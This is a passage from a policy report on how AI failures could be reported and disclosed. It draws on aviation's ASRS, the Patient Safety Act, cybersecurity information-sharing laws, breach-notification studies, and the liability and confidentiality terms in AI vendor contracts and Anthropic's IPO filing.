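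The objection about unions applies less to ASRS, which takes reports directly from individuals. A reporting system for AI failures could do the same, so it would not need each company's consent. But legislators would have to override non-disclosure clauses, and the employee would need a reason to file. She has no license to protect and is more likely to fear losing her job or seeing her words in a patient's lawsuit, neither of which a waiver like the FAA's would prevent.

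A regulator's promise would also protect an AI company less than it protects a pilot. The FAA controls the penalty that a pilot fears most, but the company could face the insurance regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, a state attorney general and private plaintiffs, and one agency could not make promises for the rest. Congress could bind them all. It could also keep reports out of lawsuits, as it has done with some health care records, but the patients would then have a harder time proving their case.

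Removing names also gives less protection when only a handful of companies train frontier models. ASRS at first left out aircraft models as well as airlines, but its staff have since searched the database for faults on Boeing 737s, presumably because a warning about equipment is of little use if nobody knows which equipment it concerns. An AI database would also have to choose whether to name the underlying model.

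AI reports may also need much more data than a pilot's narrative. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what to record when an attacker compromises an AI agent. Their answers included the agent's memory, its permissions, the tools it used and the messages it exchanged. They worried that such records could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system. NASA limits these risks by destroying the original reports, but destroying an agent's logs could make its failure impossible to reproduce. A neutral agency could instead keep a short account while the company preserved the logs.

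Those logs could give AI an advantage over ASRS. The National Research Council contrasts voluntary reports with the flight-recorder data that some airlines collect from every flight on suitably equipped aircraft. Companies could similarly count all of an agent's runs, which would provide the measure of exposure that voluntary reports lack. They would still have to recognize which runs had failed.

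Confidential reporting looks most promising in a single industry where individuals can report on their own and one regulator can impose most of the penalties. Wei and Heim's objections apply most strongly to a single voluntary system for all general-purpose AI. Aviation may not need a new system, because a pilot who got dangerous advice from an AI tool in the cockpit could already report it to NASA.

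## Privileged reports in health care and cybersecurity

Pilots report to NASA as individuals, but an AI company reporting a failure has lawyers, insurers, several regulators and possible plaintiffs to consider, as does a hospital that has harmed a patient or a hacked utility. Congress has passed laws to protect reports made by hospitals and by companies under cyberattack. The hospital law is the more useful precedent because federal auditors have evaluated its results twice.

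### How a hospital's analysis becomes privileged

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital share reports of medical harm with a patient safety organization (PSO), a private or public body that analyzes such reports. Working with a PSO is voluntary. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the federal health department, certifies PSOs but doesn't fund their work.

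Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to warn nurses when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A software update makes the tool ignore temperatures recorded in Fahrenheit. The tool then misses 30 patients with sepsis, and one of them dies. The hospital's safety staff interview the nurses, trace the problem to the update and write an analysis for the hospital's patient safety organization (PSO).

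Under the U.S. Code, such an analysis is "patient safety work product" if the hospital developed it for reporting to a PSO, reported it, and could use it to improve care. With limited exceptions, nobody can then obtain the analysis by subpoena, in discovery or through a public-records request, or use it as evidence in court or in a disciplinary hearing. The act overrides state law, so it binds far more people than the FAA's promise not to penalize pilots. Unlike attorney-client privilege, this protection doesn't require a lawyer to direct the work.

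The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, or any other original record. It also doesn't cover information that exists separately from the reporting system, even if a copy is sent to a PSO. The dead patient's family can therefore get her chart, and probably the tool's ordinary activity logs, but not the document in which the staff worked out that the update had caused the failure.

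### Documents with two purposes

Many hospitals must also report serious harm to their state, and courts have had to decide whether the act protects a report that serves both purposes. *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), an evaluation by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), summarizes the main rulings. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court protected a pharmacy's incident reports. But Kentucky's supreme court ruled in 2014 that the act didn't protect reports created to comply with state law, and Florida's came to a similar conclusion in 2017. The US Supreme Court declined to review either decision.

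In a second case in 2016, the Kentucky court held that documents are privileged if their sole purpose is reporting to a patient safety organization (PSO). The same year, the health department issued guidance that material prepared for any other purpose is not protected.

Capital One lost its privilege claim because of a similar question about a document's purpose. A hospital can reduce the risk by writing one document for the state and another for its PSO, but staff investigating a death may not know at first which rules apply. One PSO told the inspector general that some Florida hospitals don't report safety information because they are unsure whether it will be protected.

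The narrower reading is well justified, though. If sending a copy to a PSO made the original privileged, a hospital could hide any report the law required it to write.

### How reports reach the national database

Congress also wanted lessons to spread beyond each PSO's members, so the act created a national Network of Patient Safety Databases. A PSO that chooses to contribute sends its reports to a contractor, which removes details that could identify the hospital, the patient or the person who reported. AHRQ and other parts of the health department never see the identifiable version. AHRQ then publishes statistics from the remaining data.

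The contractor was ready to receive reports in 2012, but by 2017 it had not passed any to the national database, because its de-identification method made the reports much less useful. The public website opened in June 2019.

The database accepts only reports in AHRQ's standard forms, the Common Formats, so that researchers can compare them. Many events don't fit these forms well. One hospital told the inspector general that it put as many as half of its events in the "other" category, and one PSO said it put up to 80% there. If the forms have no good category for the sepsis tool's failure, staff might also file it under "other," and a researcher looking for AI failures wouldn't find it.

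### What the two evaluations found

The HHS inspector general evaluated the program again in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). This evaluation used different methods from the earlier one, so some of their findings can't be compared directly.

| | 2019 evaluation | 2025 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from hospitals | Survey of a random sample of 600; 474 replied | Interviews with four |
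| Evidence from PSOs | Survey of all 82; 74 replied | AHRQ's 2023 survey, answered by 74 of 108; interviews with five |
| Hospitals working with a PSO | 59% | No new estimate |
| Doubts about legal protection | A challenge for 27% of participating hospitals and a factor for nearly three-quarters of the others | Still present, but not measured |
| PSOs using the Common Formats | 43 of 74 | 23 of the 44 that worked with hospitals |
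| National database | 1.8 million records; 18 PSOs had contributed | 200,110 reports in 2022, from three PSOs |

The 2019 percentages are good estimates for general hospitals at the time. The 2025 interviews show what hospitals fear, but they can't show whether doubts about the law have become more or less common. Some hospitals don't trust the privilege to hold up in a lawsuit. State inspectors working on behalf of Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, have asked hospitals for privileged material. Some hospitals also worry that the health department will punish them for events they submit to the national database, although the contractor removes the hospitals' names.

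In the 2019 survey, 97% of participating hospitals found working with a PSO valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent future harm. The survey recorded the opinions of hospitals that chose to join and did not measure harm prevented. In one case, a PSO warned its members about a malfunctioning medical device, and a hospital located its own device and fixed the problem. Nationally, 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018. That small change is weak evidence for or against PSOs, because two-thirds of participating hospitals had worked with one for five years or less.

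The national database has done much worse. One PSO told the inspector general that it collects 500,000 reports a year, more than twice what the database received from all contributors in 2022. PSOs see little benefit in contributing, partly because experts consider the published analysis too general to help a hospital prevent anything. But AHRQ can't publish much more detail unless PSOs send it more reports, and it has no power to make them do so.

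Hospitals also can't report what they haven't noticed. The 2025 evaluation cites a separate study in which hospitals failed to record 49% of harmful events in their own tracking systems. In a related memo, HHS OIG found that rules required hospitals to report only 15 of 94 recorded events externally. Together, these figures imply that for every 100 harmful events, hospitals record about 51 and must report about eight externally. A privilege might persuade hospitals to share more events, but only from the 51 they record.

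AHRQ accepted all four of the 2025 recommendations in HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program*. The inspector general's page for the report lists two as complete since March 2026: promoting patients' involvement and explaining how the database protects what hospitals send it. AHRQ still has to coordinate the program better with other safety work and make better use of technology.

### The objection that privilege hides negligence

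Experts at a patient advocacy group told the inspector general that hospitals may be using the act to avoid accountability. In their example, a hospital reports an event to its PSO only to keep the information from the patient and family. The inspector general said this would go against the act's intent, but did not establish whether it happens. An outsider would have trouble checking, because the evidence would be in privileged files.

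In the sepsis case, the family could still sue using the medical record and an expert's study of the tool, but they might not know that 29 other patients had received no warning. The hospital could argue that the family lost nothing, because its staff would never have written so frank an analysis without the privilege. That may be true of some analyses, but a hospital has its own reasons to find out why a patient died and would probably have written many such analyses anyway.

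The program also does little to gather information from patients. Most of the five PSOs interviewed in 2025 don't accept reports from patients, partly because they are unsure whether the privilege would cover those reports. AHRQ offers hospitals a process called CANDOR for telling patients about harm and resolving their claims, but only one of the five PSOs had made it part of its work. Wider use of CANDOR would answer part of the advocates' objection, because a hospital can tell a family what happened and still keep its internal analysis private.

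### Could an AI failure disappear into this system?

The act's definition of protected work does not depend on what caused the harm, so the hospital could send its PSO an analysis of an AI failure just as it could send one of a surgical mistake. Other rules would determine how much the public then learned.

If the sepsis tool counts as a medical device, the hospital must report the death to the FDA, and a version of that report would appear in the FDA's public database. The report might mention one death and a missed warning but leave out the update and the other 29 patients. If nobody had died or suffered a serious injury, the hospital would not have to report the failure, which could easily leave no public record. The same is true if the tool is software outside the FDA's rules, unless a state requires a report.

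A warning about the update could still reach many other hospitals that use the tool, because the median PSO that works with hospitals has 47 of them as members and the largest has 946. Researchers and hospitals outside that PSO wouldn't see the report, even though somebody had filed it promptly and in good faith. Those hospitals would have to learn of the failure some other way, perhaps from the vendor. The act doesn't require such failures to stay hidden, because a hospital can run a separate study of its AI tools and publish the results.

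The act also protects providers, the organizations that know least about the software. It defines a "provider" as a hospital, pharmacy, licensed clinician or similar caregiver, plus anyone the health department adds by regulation. An AI vendor doesn't obviously fit, so its own investigation of the update would get no protection. In the invented insurance case, neither the vendor nor the health insurer could use the act to protect the engineer's report on the blank field. A rehabilitation hospital could report that patients had gone home too early, but it wouldn't have the agent's logs and might never find out why.

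### Two cybersecurity laws with uncertain futures

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects businesses from liability when they share data about cyberattacks with federal agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The act covers technical information such as the internet addresses that attackers use. Companies can also share this information with each other. Public-records laws don't apply to what they give the government, and giving it doesn't waive legal privilege.

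This protection is much narrower than a hospital's. It covers sharing, but not the weak security that may have let the attackers in. If a company warns others about a malicious address, customers whose data it lost can still sue.

The 2015 law is also due to expire on 11 December 2026, when its current stopgap extension ends. Congress has already let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Geller's *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026) describes a letter from three dozen business groups that want a ten-year renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't accept a long-term renewal without a provision on speech, so the dispute has little to do with whether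 the protections work.

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services will have to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. In return, the act exempts the reports from public-records requests. Plaintiffs can't obtain a report in discovery or use it in court. The same protection covers drafts and messages created solely to prepare it. Regulators generally can't base an enforcement action on information they got only from the report. An operator's original logs and emails remain open to discovery.

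An AI law could copy this arrangement, but nobody knows yet how well it works, because most of the reporting duty hasn't taken effect. The agency missed an October 2025 deadline for its final rule and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report. Other organizations can report voluntarily, and an older program can protect what they submit from disclosure.

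Even with the rule in force, the victim of an attack would usually file the report. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the company might be unable to say whose agent it was, as Hugging Face was at first.

### Notice to attorneys general and identity theft

State data breach laws, by contrast, require companies to disclose a breach, and officials can use the disclosure against them. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) tests whether such laws reduce identity theft. All 50 states require companies to notify the people whose data they lost, but only some require notice to the state attorney general or a similar regulator. States adopted these rules at different times, which makes a comparison possible.

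Kesari compared states that adopted a given rule with a weighted mix of states that had not, using about 20 years of identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission. Kesari chose the weights so that both had similar trends in reports before adoption. The difference between them after adoption is the estimated effect of the rule.

| Rule | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
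| Notice also required for some breaches of encrypted data | −11.5% |
| Notice to the attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| A fixed deadline for notice | −9.3% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Basic notice to the people affected | −5.6% |
| A right for consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

Notice to attorneys general corresponds to about 11 fewer reports of identity theft per 100,000 people. The estimate of 9.6% is slightly below the 10.1% that Wei and Heim cite. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which used a different method, also linked notice to regulators with less reported identity theft. Its findings on deadlines and encrypted data differed from Kesari's, so the results on those two points are less certain. All of these figures cover only reported identity thefts, which are a fraction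 of the total.

Companies may have improved their security because they feared the attorney general, but Kesari's method can't separate that explanation from others. Kesari groups notice to regulators with the rules that help consumers limit the damage, for example by freezing their credit. Kesari also doubts that bad publicity alone makes companies more careful.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for such a penalty at Home Depot, which lost data on 56 million payment cards in 2014. They compared 188 stores that had a rival Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was close. They found no evidence that sales fell. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 15% drop, but their count of store visits makes a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would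 miss customers who were angry enough to avoid Home Depot whether or not a Lowe's was close.

Together, the two studies suggest that telling the public about a failure has less effect than telling someone with the expertise and power to respond. California has since tightened its own rule by requiring notice to the attorney general within 15 days of telling consumers about a breach that affects at least 500 residents (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 2026).

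Kesari's results support requiring companies to report basic facts to a regulator, without offering privilege as an incentive. They are weaker evidence against privilege for a company's analysis, because a breach notice doesn't have to include a candid account of who made which mistake. An AI law could therefore require companies to report the basic facts and protect their analysis as Schwarcz and colleagues propose.

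### What a privilege needs in order to work

A company decides what to write down in the days after a failure, long before a judge rules on whether the document is privileged, so the law has to be clear in advance. Congress gave hospitals a broad privilege but left courts to decide whether it covers documents written for two purposes. A company that relies on the 2015 cybersecurity law can't be sure the law will still be in force next month. A law for AI should list exactly which records it protects and which it doesn't, and it should stay in force for years.

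Legal certainty alone would not persuade everyone to participate. In the 2019 survey, 97% of the hospitals that had not joined said the program duplicated other safety work, and 87% cited the workload. Fewer cited legal uncertainty than either of these. AI companies that already report to California, New York and the EU might have the same objections to a new voluntary system, so one report should satisfy as many of those reporting duties as possible.

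To act on a report of an AI failure, the recipient needs engineers who can rerun the model and the authority to demand the necessary data. AHRQ has neither identifiable reports nor the power to require contributions. To get around some hospitals' distrust, the 2025 evaluation suggests that each organization run the same query on its own records and send in only the results. Several AI vendors could count missed warnings this way without handing over patients' data, though someone would still have to check that they had run the query honestly. AHRQ told the inspector general that it couldn't afford a system linking the large federal safety databases in this way.

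The recipient should also have to publish what it learns about specific causes. In the sepsis case, it could announce within weeks that an update had made a warning tool ignore Fahrenheit temperatures, and name the product so other hospitals could check their copies. The hospital and patients could stay anonymous. If Congress extended the 2005 act to AI vendors without this requirement, the family would lose access to the vendor's analysis as well as the hospital's, and a hospital outside the PSO could install the same faulty update.

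## AI contracts that outsiders can read

The hospital would have signed a contract with the vendor to get the sepsis tool. A researcher can learn from such a contract which losses the two sides foresaw, who agreed to bear them, and what the hospital may say in public after a failure. The contract doesn't show whether a failure happened or what anyone paid. A vendor may pay more than it owes to keep a good customer, or it may dispute every claim.

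Most AI contracts are private, but outsiders can read the standard terms that developers post online, some contracts that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and some government contracts.

### The clauses that matter after a failure

Suppose an online marketplace pays a vendor $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year, for an AI agent that handles refunds. After an update, the agent starts refunding buyers who never sent their goods back. By the time anyone notices, the marketplace has paid out $900,000 that it can't recover. It also owes $400,000 to sellers who lost their goods and loses $700,000 in profit as other sellers leave, for a total loss of $2 million.

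The marketplace's lawyers would probably look first for a warranty, a promise about how well the product works. If the vendor promised that the agent would follow the marketplace's refund rules, it has broken that promise. If the vendor sold the agent "as is", the marketplace may have no claim under the contract.

Even a good claim may be worth little, because many contracts exclude indirect or "consequential" losses, which often include lost profits, and cap liability for the rest. The exceptions to a cap are worth reading closely because they show which failures a customer worried about enough to bargain over. An indemnity is often exempt from the cap, but it would help the marketplace only if it covered claims like the sellers'.

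Other clauses control what each side can learn and repeat. An incident-notice clause requires one side to tell the other about a failure, so the marketplace might learn that the same update had misled another customer's agent. An audit right lets the customer inspect logs or test records. Without that right, the marketplace may have to accept the vendor's explanation of the cause, and a confidentiality clause may forbid the marketplace from repeating it.

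Some software licenses also forbid customers to publish test results. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded by adding the ban to its license. Courts don't always uphold these bans. In 2003 a New York judge stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers that they needed its consent to publish reviews or test results.

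### A $2 million loss and a $120,000 cap

Assume that the vendor is at fault, and that the refunds and the sellers' claims both count as direct losses. The most the vendor would owe depends on the terms:

| Terms | Vendor owes at most | Marketplace bears at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees, lost profits excluded | $120,000 | $1,880,000 |
| The same, but the marketplace has paid only three months' fees | $30,000 | $1,970,000 |
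| Cap of five times annual fees, lost profits excluded | $600,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Cap of one year's fees, lost profits excluded, plus an uncapped indemnity for the sellers' claims | $520,000 | $1,480,000 |
| No cap, lost profits excluded | $1,300,000 | $700,000 |

With a cap of one year's fees, the vendor covers 6% of the loss. If the cap counts only fees already paid, a new customer recovers even less, even though it has had the least time to learn how the agent behaves.

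Vendors have a fair argument for low liability caps. A firm that charges $120,000 can't cover $2 million mistakes for all its customers without raising its prices, and the marketplace is better placed to limit how much the agent can refund in a day. But a low cap gives the vendor less reason to prevent large mistakes, because under the contract a $2 million failure costs it no more than a $120,000 one.

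### Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer can recover at most the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. The terms exclude recovery for lost profits, revenue and data, and the limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent or the loss was foreseeable. The same limits apply to Anthropic's claims against the customer. Anthropic provides its models' outputs "as is" and makes the customer responsible for deciding when a person should review them.

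The main exception to the cap is for indemnities. Anthropic promises to cover claims that a customer's paid use of its models, or the models' output, violates someone's intellectual property. It does not promise to cover claims about other harm, so the marketplace would get no indemnity for the sellers' $400,000. The customer must cover claims against Anthropic over data the customer supplied or its breaches of the usage rules.

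Copyright indemnities spread quickly once customers began to worry about copyright suits. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google among the companies that had offered one by the end of 2023. Competition can evidently push developers to accept a risk, but Anthropic has not yet accepted the risk of wrong answers in its standard terms.

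OpenAI's terms are similar in several respects. Its *Service Terms* extend its indemnity for large business customers to claims about outputs. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*, a page in an archive of companies' online terms, shows that OpenAI's business terms exclude indirect losses for both sides. The archive found this kind of clause at 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so the clause reveals little about AI in particular. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI also accepts no liability for "beta" services, so a customer could recover nothing under the contract for losses from a new agent that OpenAI still called a beta.

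Anthropic's main terms don't forbid customers to publish test results, and they treat a customer's prompts and the model's answers as the customer's own confidential information. The marketplace could therefore publish the agent's bad decisions, as long as it protected its own customers' privacy, but Anthropic would need the marketplace's permission to publish them.

The marketplace would have less freedom to explain the cause. If Anthropic told it privately what had gone wrong, that explanation would probably be confidential, and the marketplace could disclose it only if a law or court order required it to. Even then, the marketplace would usually have to warn Anthropic first and cooperate with efforts to narrow the disclosure. A voluntary report to a neutral agency like NASA would not clearly fit the exception for legally required disclosures.

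The customer might not get an explanation, because the main terms give it no audit right and don't oblige Anthropic to report incidents. A separate data-processing agreement also applies, and EU law requires firms that process personal data for a customer to report breaches of that data, but a wrong refund isn't a data breach. In a 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI promised to notify customers when an update "materially reduces" what a service can do, but an update that introduces a mistake might not qualify.

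Disputes over Anthropic's terms go to a single arbitrator, in San Francisco for most customers and in Dublin for European ones. Customers also give up the right to join a class action. Arbitration is private, so a dispute like the marketplace's would rarely leave a public record like that of *Benavides v. Tesla*.

A developer's terms can also bind firms that never dealt with the developer. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* records three software contracts in which a vendor requires its customers to accept Anthropic's current terms and its warning that outputs may be false.

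Researchers also need the version of the terms that was in force during the period they are studying. The version in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* took effect on 17 June 2025, and Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

Standard terms match small customers' contracts most closely. Customers who negotiate may get different terms, according to a 2024 comparison in Legal Evolution, a website about the legal industry. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI could ask for a higher liability cap, prompt notice of failures and a right to inspect logs, but outsiders usually can't see whether it got them. The largest losses may well happen under these negotiated contracts.

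### What Anthropic's stock market filing contains

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file its important contracts with the SEC, but contracts made in the ordinary course of business are mostly exempt. A sales contract with a customer normally counts as ordinary unless the company's business depends substantially on it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, follows this pattern. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the filing's 33 exhibits, which include financing agreements, office leases, a chip lease and employee stock plans, but no customer contract for Claude. Some exhibits deal with indemnification, but in such filings this usually means a company's promise to protect its own directors and officers.

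Large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out. SEC rules let a company remove information that it treats as private and that is not material to investors. Rijo reports that Anthropic withheld chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, among other things. Outsiders can still learn that Anthropic pays Broadcom 9% interest on the notes that cover its chip rent, rising to 13% during a breach, but not what Anthropic would owe a large customer whose records its agent deleted.

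A contract missing from one company's filings may appear in the other party's. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus discloses that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing power and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. But Anthropic's deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings. Searching a customer's filings could also turn up its AI contract, but only if the contract was important enough to the customer's investors.

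The filing's risk factors, which warn investors what could go wrong, are more useful here than the exhibits. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects it could face claims for negligence, defective products and failure to warn, and that it is unsettled whether the law will treat AI as a product or a service, which could affect how much Anthropic owes.

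Anthropic warned in an earlier version of its prospectus that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over rogue agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), which describes the same version, reports that customers and users could bring such claims. One likely reason for the warning is that a cap binds only the people who agreed to it. The sellers in the marketplace example never signed the vendor's contract, so they could try to sue the vendor directly for the full $400,000.

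The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement is a rare public figure for what an AI developer paid, though it concerned copyright and not a malfunction. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes other parts of the same warning.

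Risk factors are good evidence of what a company's lawyers think could go wrong, but weak evidence of how likely it is. Lawyers include remote dangers because investors can sue over a risk that the company failed to mention. Investors can also sue when a company describes something that has already happened as merely possible, so companies have a reason to disclose real incidents. The filing appears to describe the four break-ins that Anthropic had made public by September, and according to Almazora, it adds that the sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours.

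### Contracts with the Pentagon and other public bodies

US government websites list the price, dates and a short description of many federal contracts. Reading the full text usually takes a public-records request, and vendors can ask the agency to withhold their commercial secrets.

In 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site The Intercept later reported on the text of Pentagon contracts with AI companies, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, quotes some of it. The companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of the dangers future models might pose. The stated aim was to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise".

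These passages show that the Pentagon foresaw failures and wanted early warning of them, but they don't show who would pay for a failure. The forecasts would go to the Pentagon, not the public. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and she wants independent assessments instead. This is a strong objection to relying on the companies alone. But their staff know the most about models nobody else has seen, so the Pentagon would lose useful information by not asking them.

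Federal contracts are also a poor guide to private ones. An agency generally can't promise to cover a vendor's losses without limit, because it can't commit money that Congress hasn't approved. It would have trouble accepting the indemnity that Anthropic's standard terms require from customers. The Pentagon made its 2025 agreement with OpenAI under a special authority exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules, so outsiders can't assume the government's standard published clauses apply.

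Contracts with public hospitals, universities and cities are probably more informative, because these institutions buy many of the same products as private organizations. Journalists used such contracts to expose clauses that hid faults in electronic health records.

### Gag clauses in electronic health records

In a 2009 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ross Koppel and David Kreda criticized the "hold harmless" clauses in health-record vendors' contracts. The clauses left hospitals and clinicians liable even when faulty software had contributed to a patient's injury. Vendors justified the clauses by arguing that a trained clinician should catch a software error before it hurts anyone. AI developers use similar reasoning when they make customers responsible for checking outputs.

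Contracts could also stop hospitals from telling others about the faults. Senator Chuck Grassley questioned vendors about both practices in October 2009. Two years later, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, warned that such clauses discouraged users from sharing safety problems. The committee wanted users to be free to share screenshots, since a confusing display is hard to describe in words.

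In 2015, Politico obtained 11 health-record contracts through public-records requests to hospitals and health systems. All but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. Vendors replied that the clauses protected only their intellectual property and that they rarely invoked them. That may be true, but a clause can keep people quiet even if the vendor never enforces it. A nurse who asks the hospital's lawyer whether she may post a screenshot of a dosing error will probably hear that she shouldn't risk it.

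Congress responded in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the act, a vendor that wants federal certification for its health-record software may not restrict communication about the software's usability, its security or users' experiences with it. Certification matters to vendors because hospitals that don't use certified software can lose Medicare money.

Under the health department's 2020 rule, vendors could not restrict reports of hazards to government agencies, accreditation bodies or patient safety organizations at all. For other communications, they could still protect intellectual property, parts of the software that users don't see, and products in testing before release, and could set some limits on screenshots. The rule also stopped vendors from enforcing old gag clauses and required them to tell customers so.

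The ban did not cover hold-harmless clauses, so a hospital that could now describe a fault in public might still have to pay for the harm the fault caused.

### What the ban changed

The ban gave hospitals a right to speak that many of their contracts had put in doubt. There appears to be no before-and-after study of whether hospitals used that right or whether vendors fixed faults sooner as a result.

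In June 2021, two months after vendors had to start complying, researchers at the University of Michigan published a prominent study of a sepsis warning tool from Epic, a large health-record vendor. They found that the tool had missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The timing is only weak evidence that the ban helped, because researchers had published critical studies of health-record software before it, including one that Koppel led in 2005.

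Researchers could test whether vendors had removed the clauses by repeating Politico's records requests and comparing new contracts with the ones from 2015. Testing whether staff speak more freely would be harder, because a hospital may also keep quiet to avoid a lawsuit or to stay on good terms with a vendor it can't easily replace.

### Whether any AI law protects customers who speak

No AI law covered so far contains a similar ban. California's SB 53 overrides some contracts that would silence a frontier developer's employees, but not the developer's contracts with customers. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and a private contract can't cancel that duty. But the act doesn't give these organizations a general right to warn the public or other customers.

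Two older US laws cover part of the gap. The Cures Act ban probably applies to an AI tool that a vendor builds into certified health-record software, which would include many hospital warning systems. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from reviewing a product. It protects a person who criticizes a chatbot but doesn't clearly protect a company that publishes an agent's error rate.

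Congress could extend the Cures Act's approach to AI, but most AI products don't need federal certification, so Congress would need another way to enforce it. For example, agencies could refuse to buy from vendors that forbid any of their customers to report failures or publish test results. Vendors could still protect their code and security details, as they can under the health-record rule.

In the invented insurance case, such a rule would let the health insurer publish the agent's error rate and warn other insurers about blank fields. It wouldn't require either, and because patients are already suing, the insurer's lawyers might well advise against both.

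## Anonymized databases of contracts and losses

A health insurer that won't publish its AI agent's error rate may still be willing to share its contract with a company that removes the names and combines it with thousands of others. These companies can see negotiated contracts that outsiders rarely see. Banks and insurers have pooled records of their losses in a similar way for years.

### From a signed contract to a percentage

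Suppose the online marketplace that pays $120,000 a year for a refund agent wants to know whether its contract is typical. It uploads the contract to TermScout, a company that rates contracts for subscribers. According to TermScout's *Are my contracts shared*, other customers can't see the contract, but anonymized details from it may go into the company's benchmarks. A summary of TermScout's terms confirms that the company may use customers' data after anonymizing it.

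TermScout then answers a fixed set of questions about the contract. TermScout's *Contract Clause Database* (2026) lists many of these questions, including how high each side's liability cap is, whether the vendor promises that the product will match its documentation, and what audit rights the customer has. TermScout records the answers as one row in a database, without the marketplace's name. When TermScout publishes the share of contracts with a cap, that row counts as one contract.

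Most of the contract's details are lost by then. A reader of the percentage can't tell that the fee was $120,000 or that the agent could issue refunds without approval. The fixed questions also limit what anyone can learn later. TermScout's list includes a question about notice of data breaches but none about notice of other failures or about whether customers may publish test results, so its answers would not show how common DeWitt clauses are in AI contracts.

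### Whose contracts TermScout and Common Paper see

TermScout takes its benchmark data mainly from standard forms that vendors post online and adds some negotiated contracts, although its *Market-Tested Contracts* says the company uses only public contracts. Either way, its figures mostly describe the terms vendors offer before negotiation.

Vendors can also submit their own contracts to TermScout for certification. TermScout's *Leveraging AI for Reliable Contract Certification* (2024) explains that a contract passes only if the company rates it as balanced or favorable to customers and finds no "deal breaker" clauses. TermScout's public list of certified contracts is therefore not representative of the market. The list includes TermScout's own contract, which the company ranks in the top 2% of vendor forms. TermScout separately lists seven reviews of AI terms, and it rated the terms as favorable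 to the vendor in six of them. Seven reviews are too few to generalize from, especially if the vendors asked for them.

The best-documented TermScout figures are in a 2022 Legal Evolution article on low-risk technology contracts under US law. Mooz, who wrote it, was TermScout's chief product officer, so it isn't an independent study, but it gives the number of contracts in each group. Customers asked for unlimited liability in more than half of their own forms, but vendors kept a cap in almost 93% of negotiated contracts. Customers did win exceptions, as more than 75% of the negotiated contracts excluded some claims from the cap, compared with about 43% of vendors' forms.

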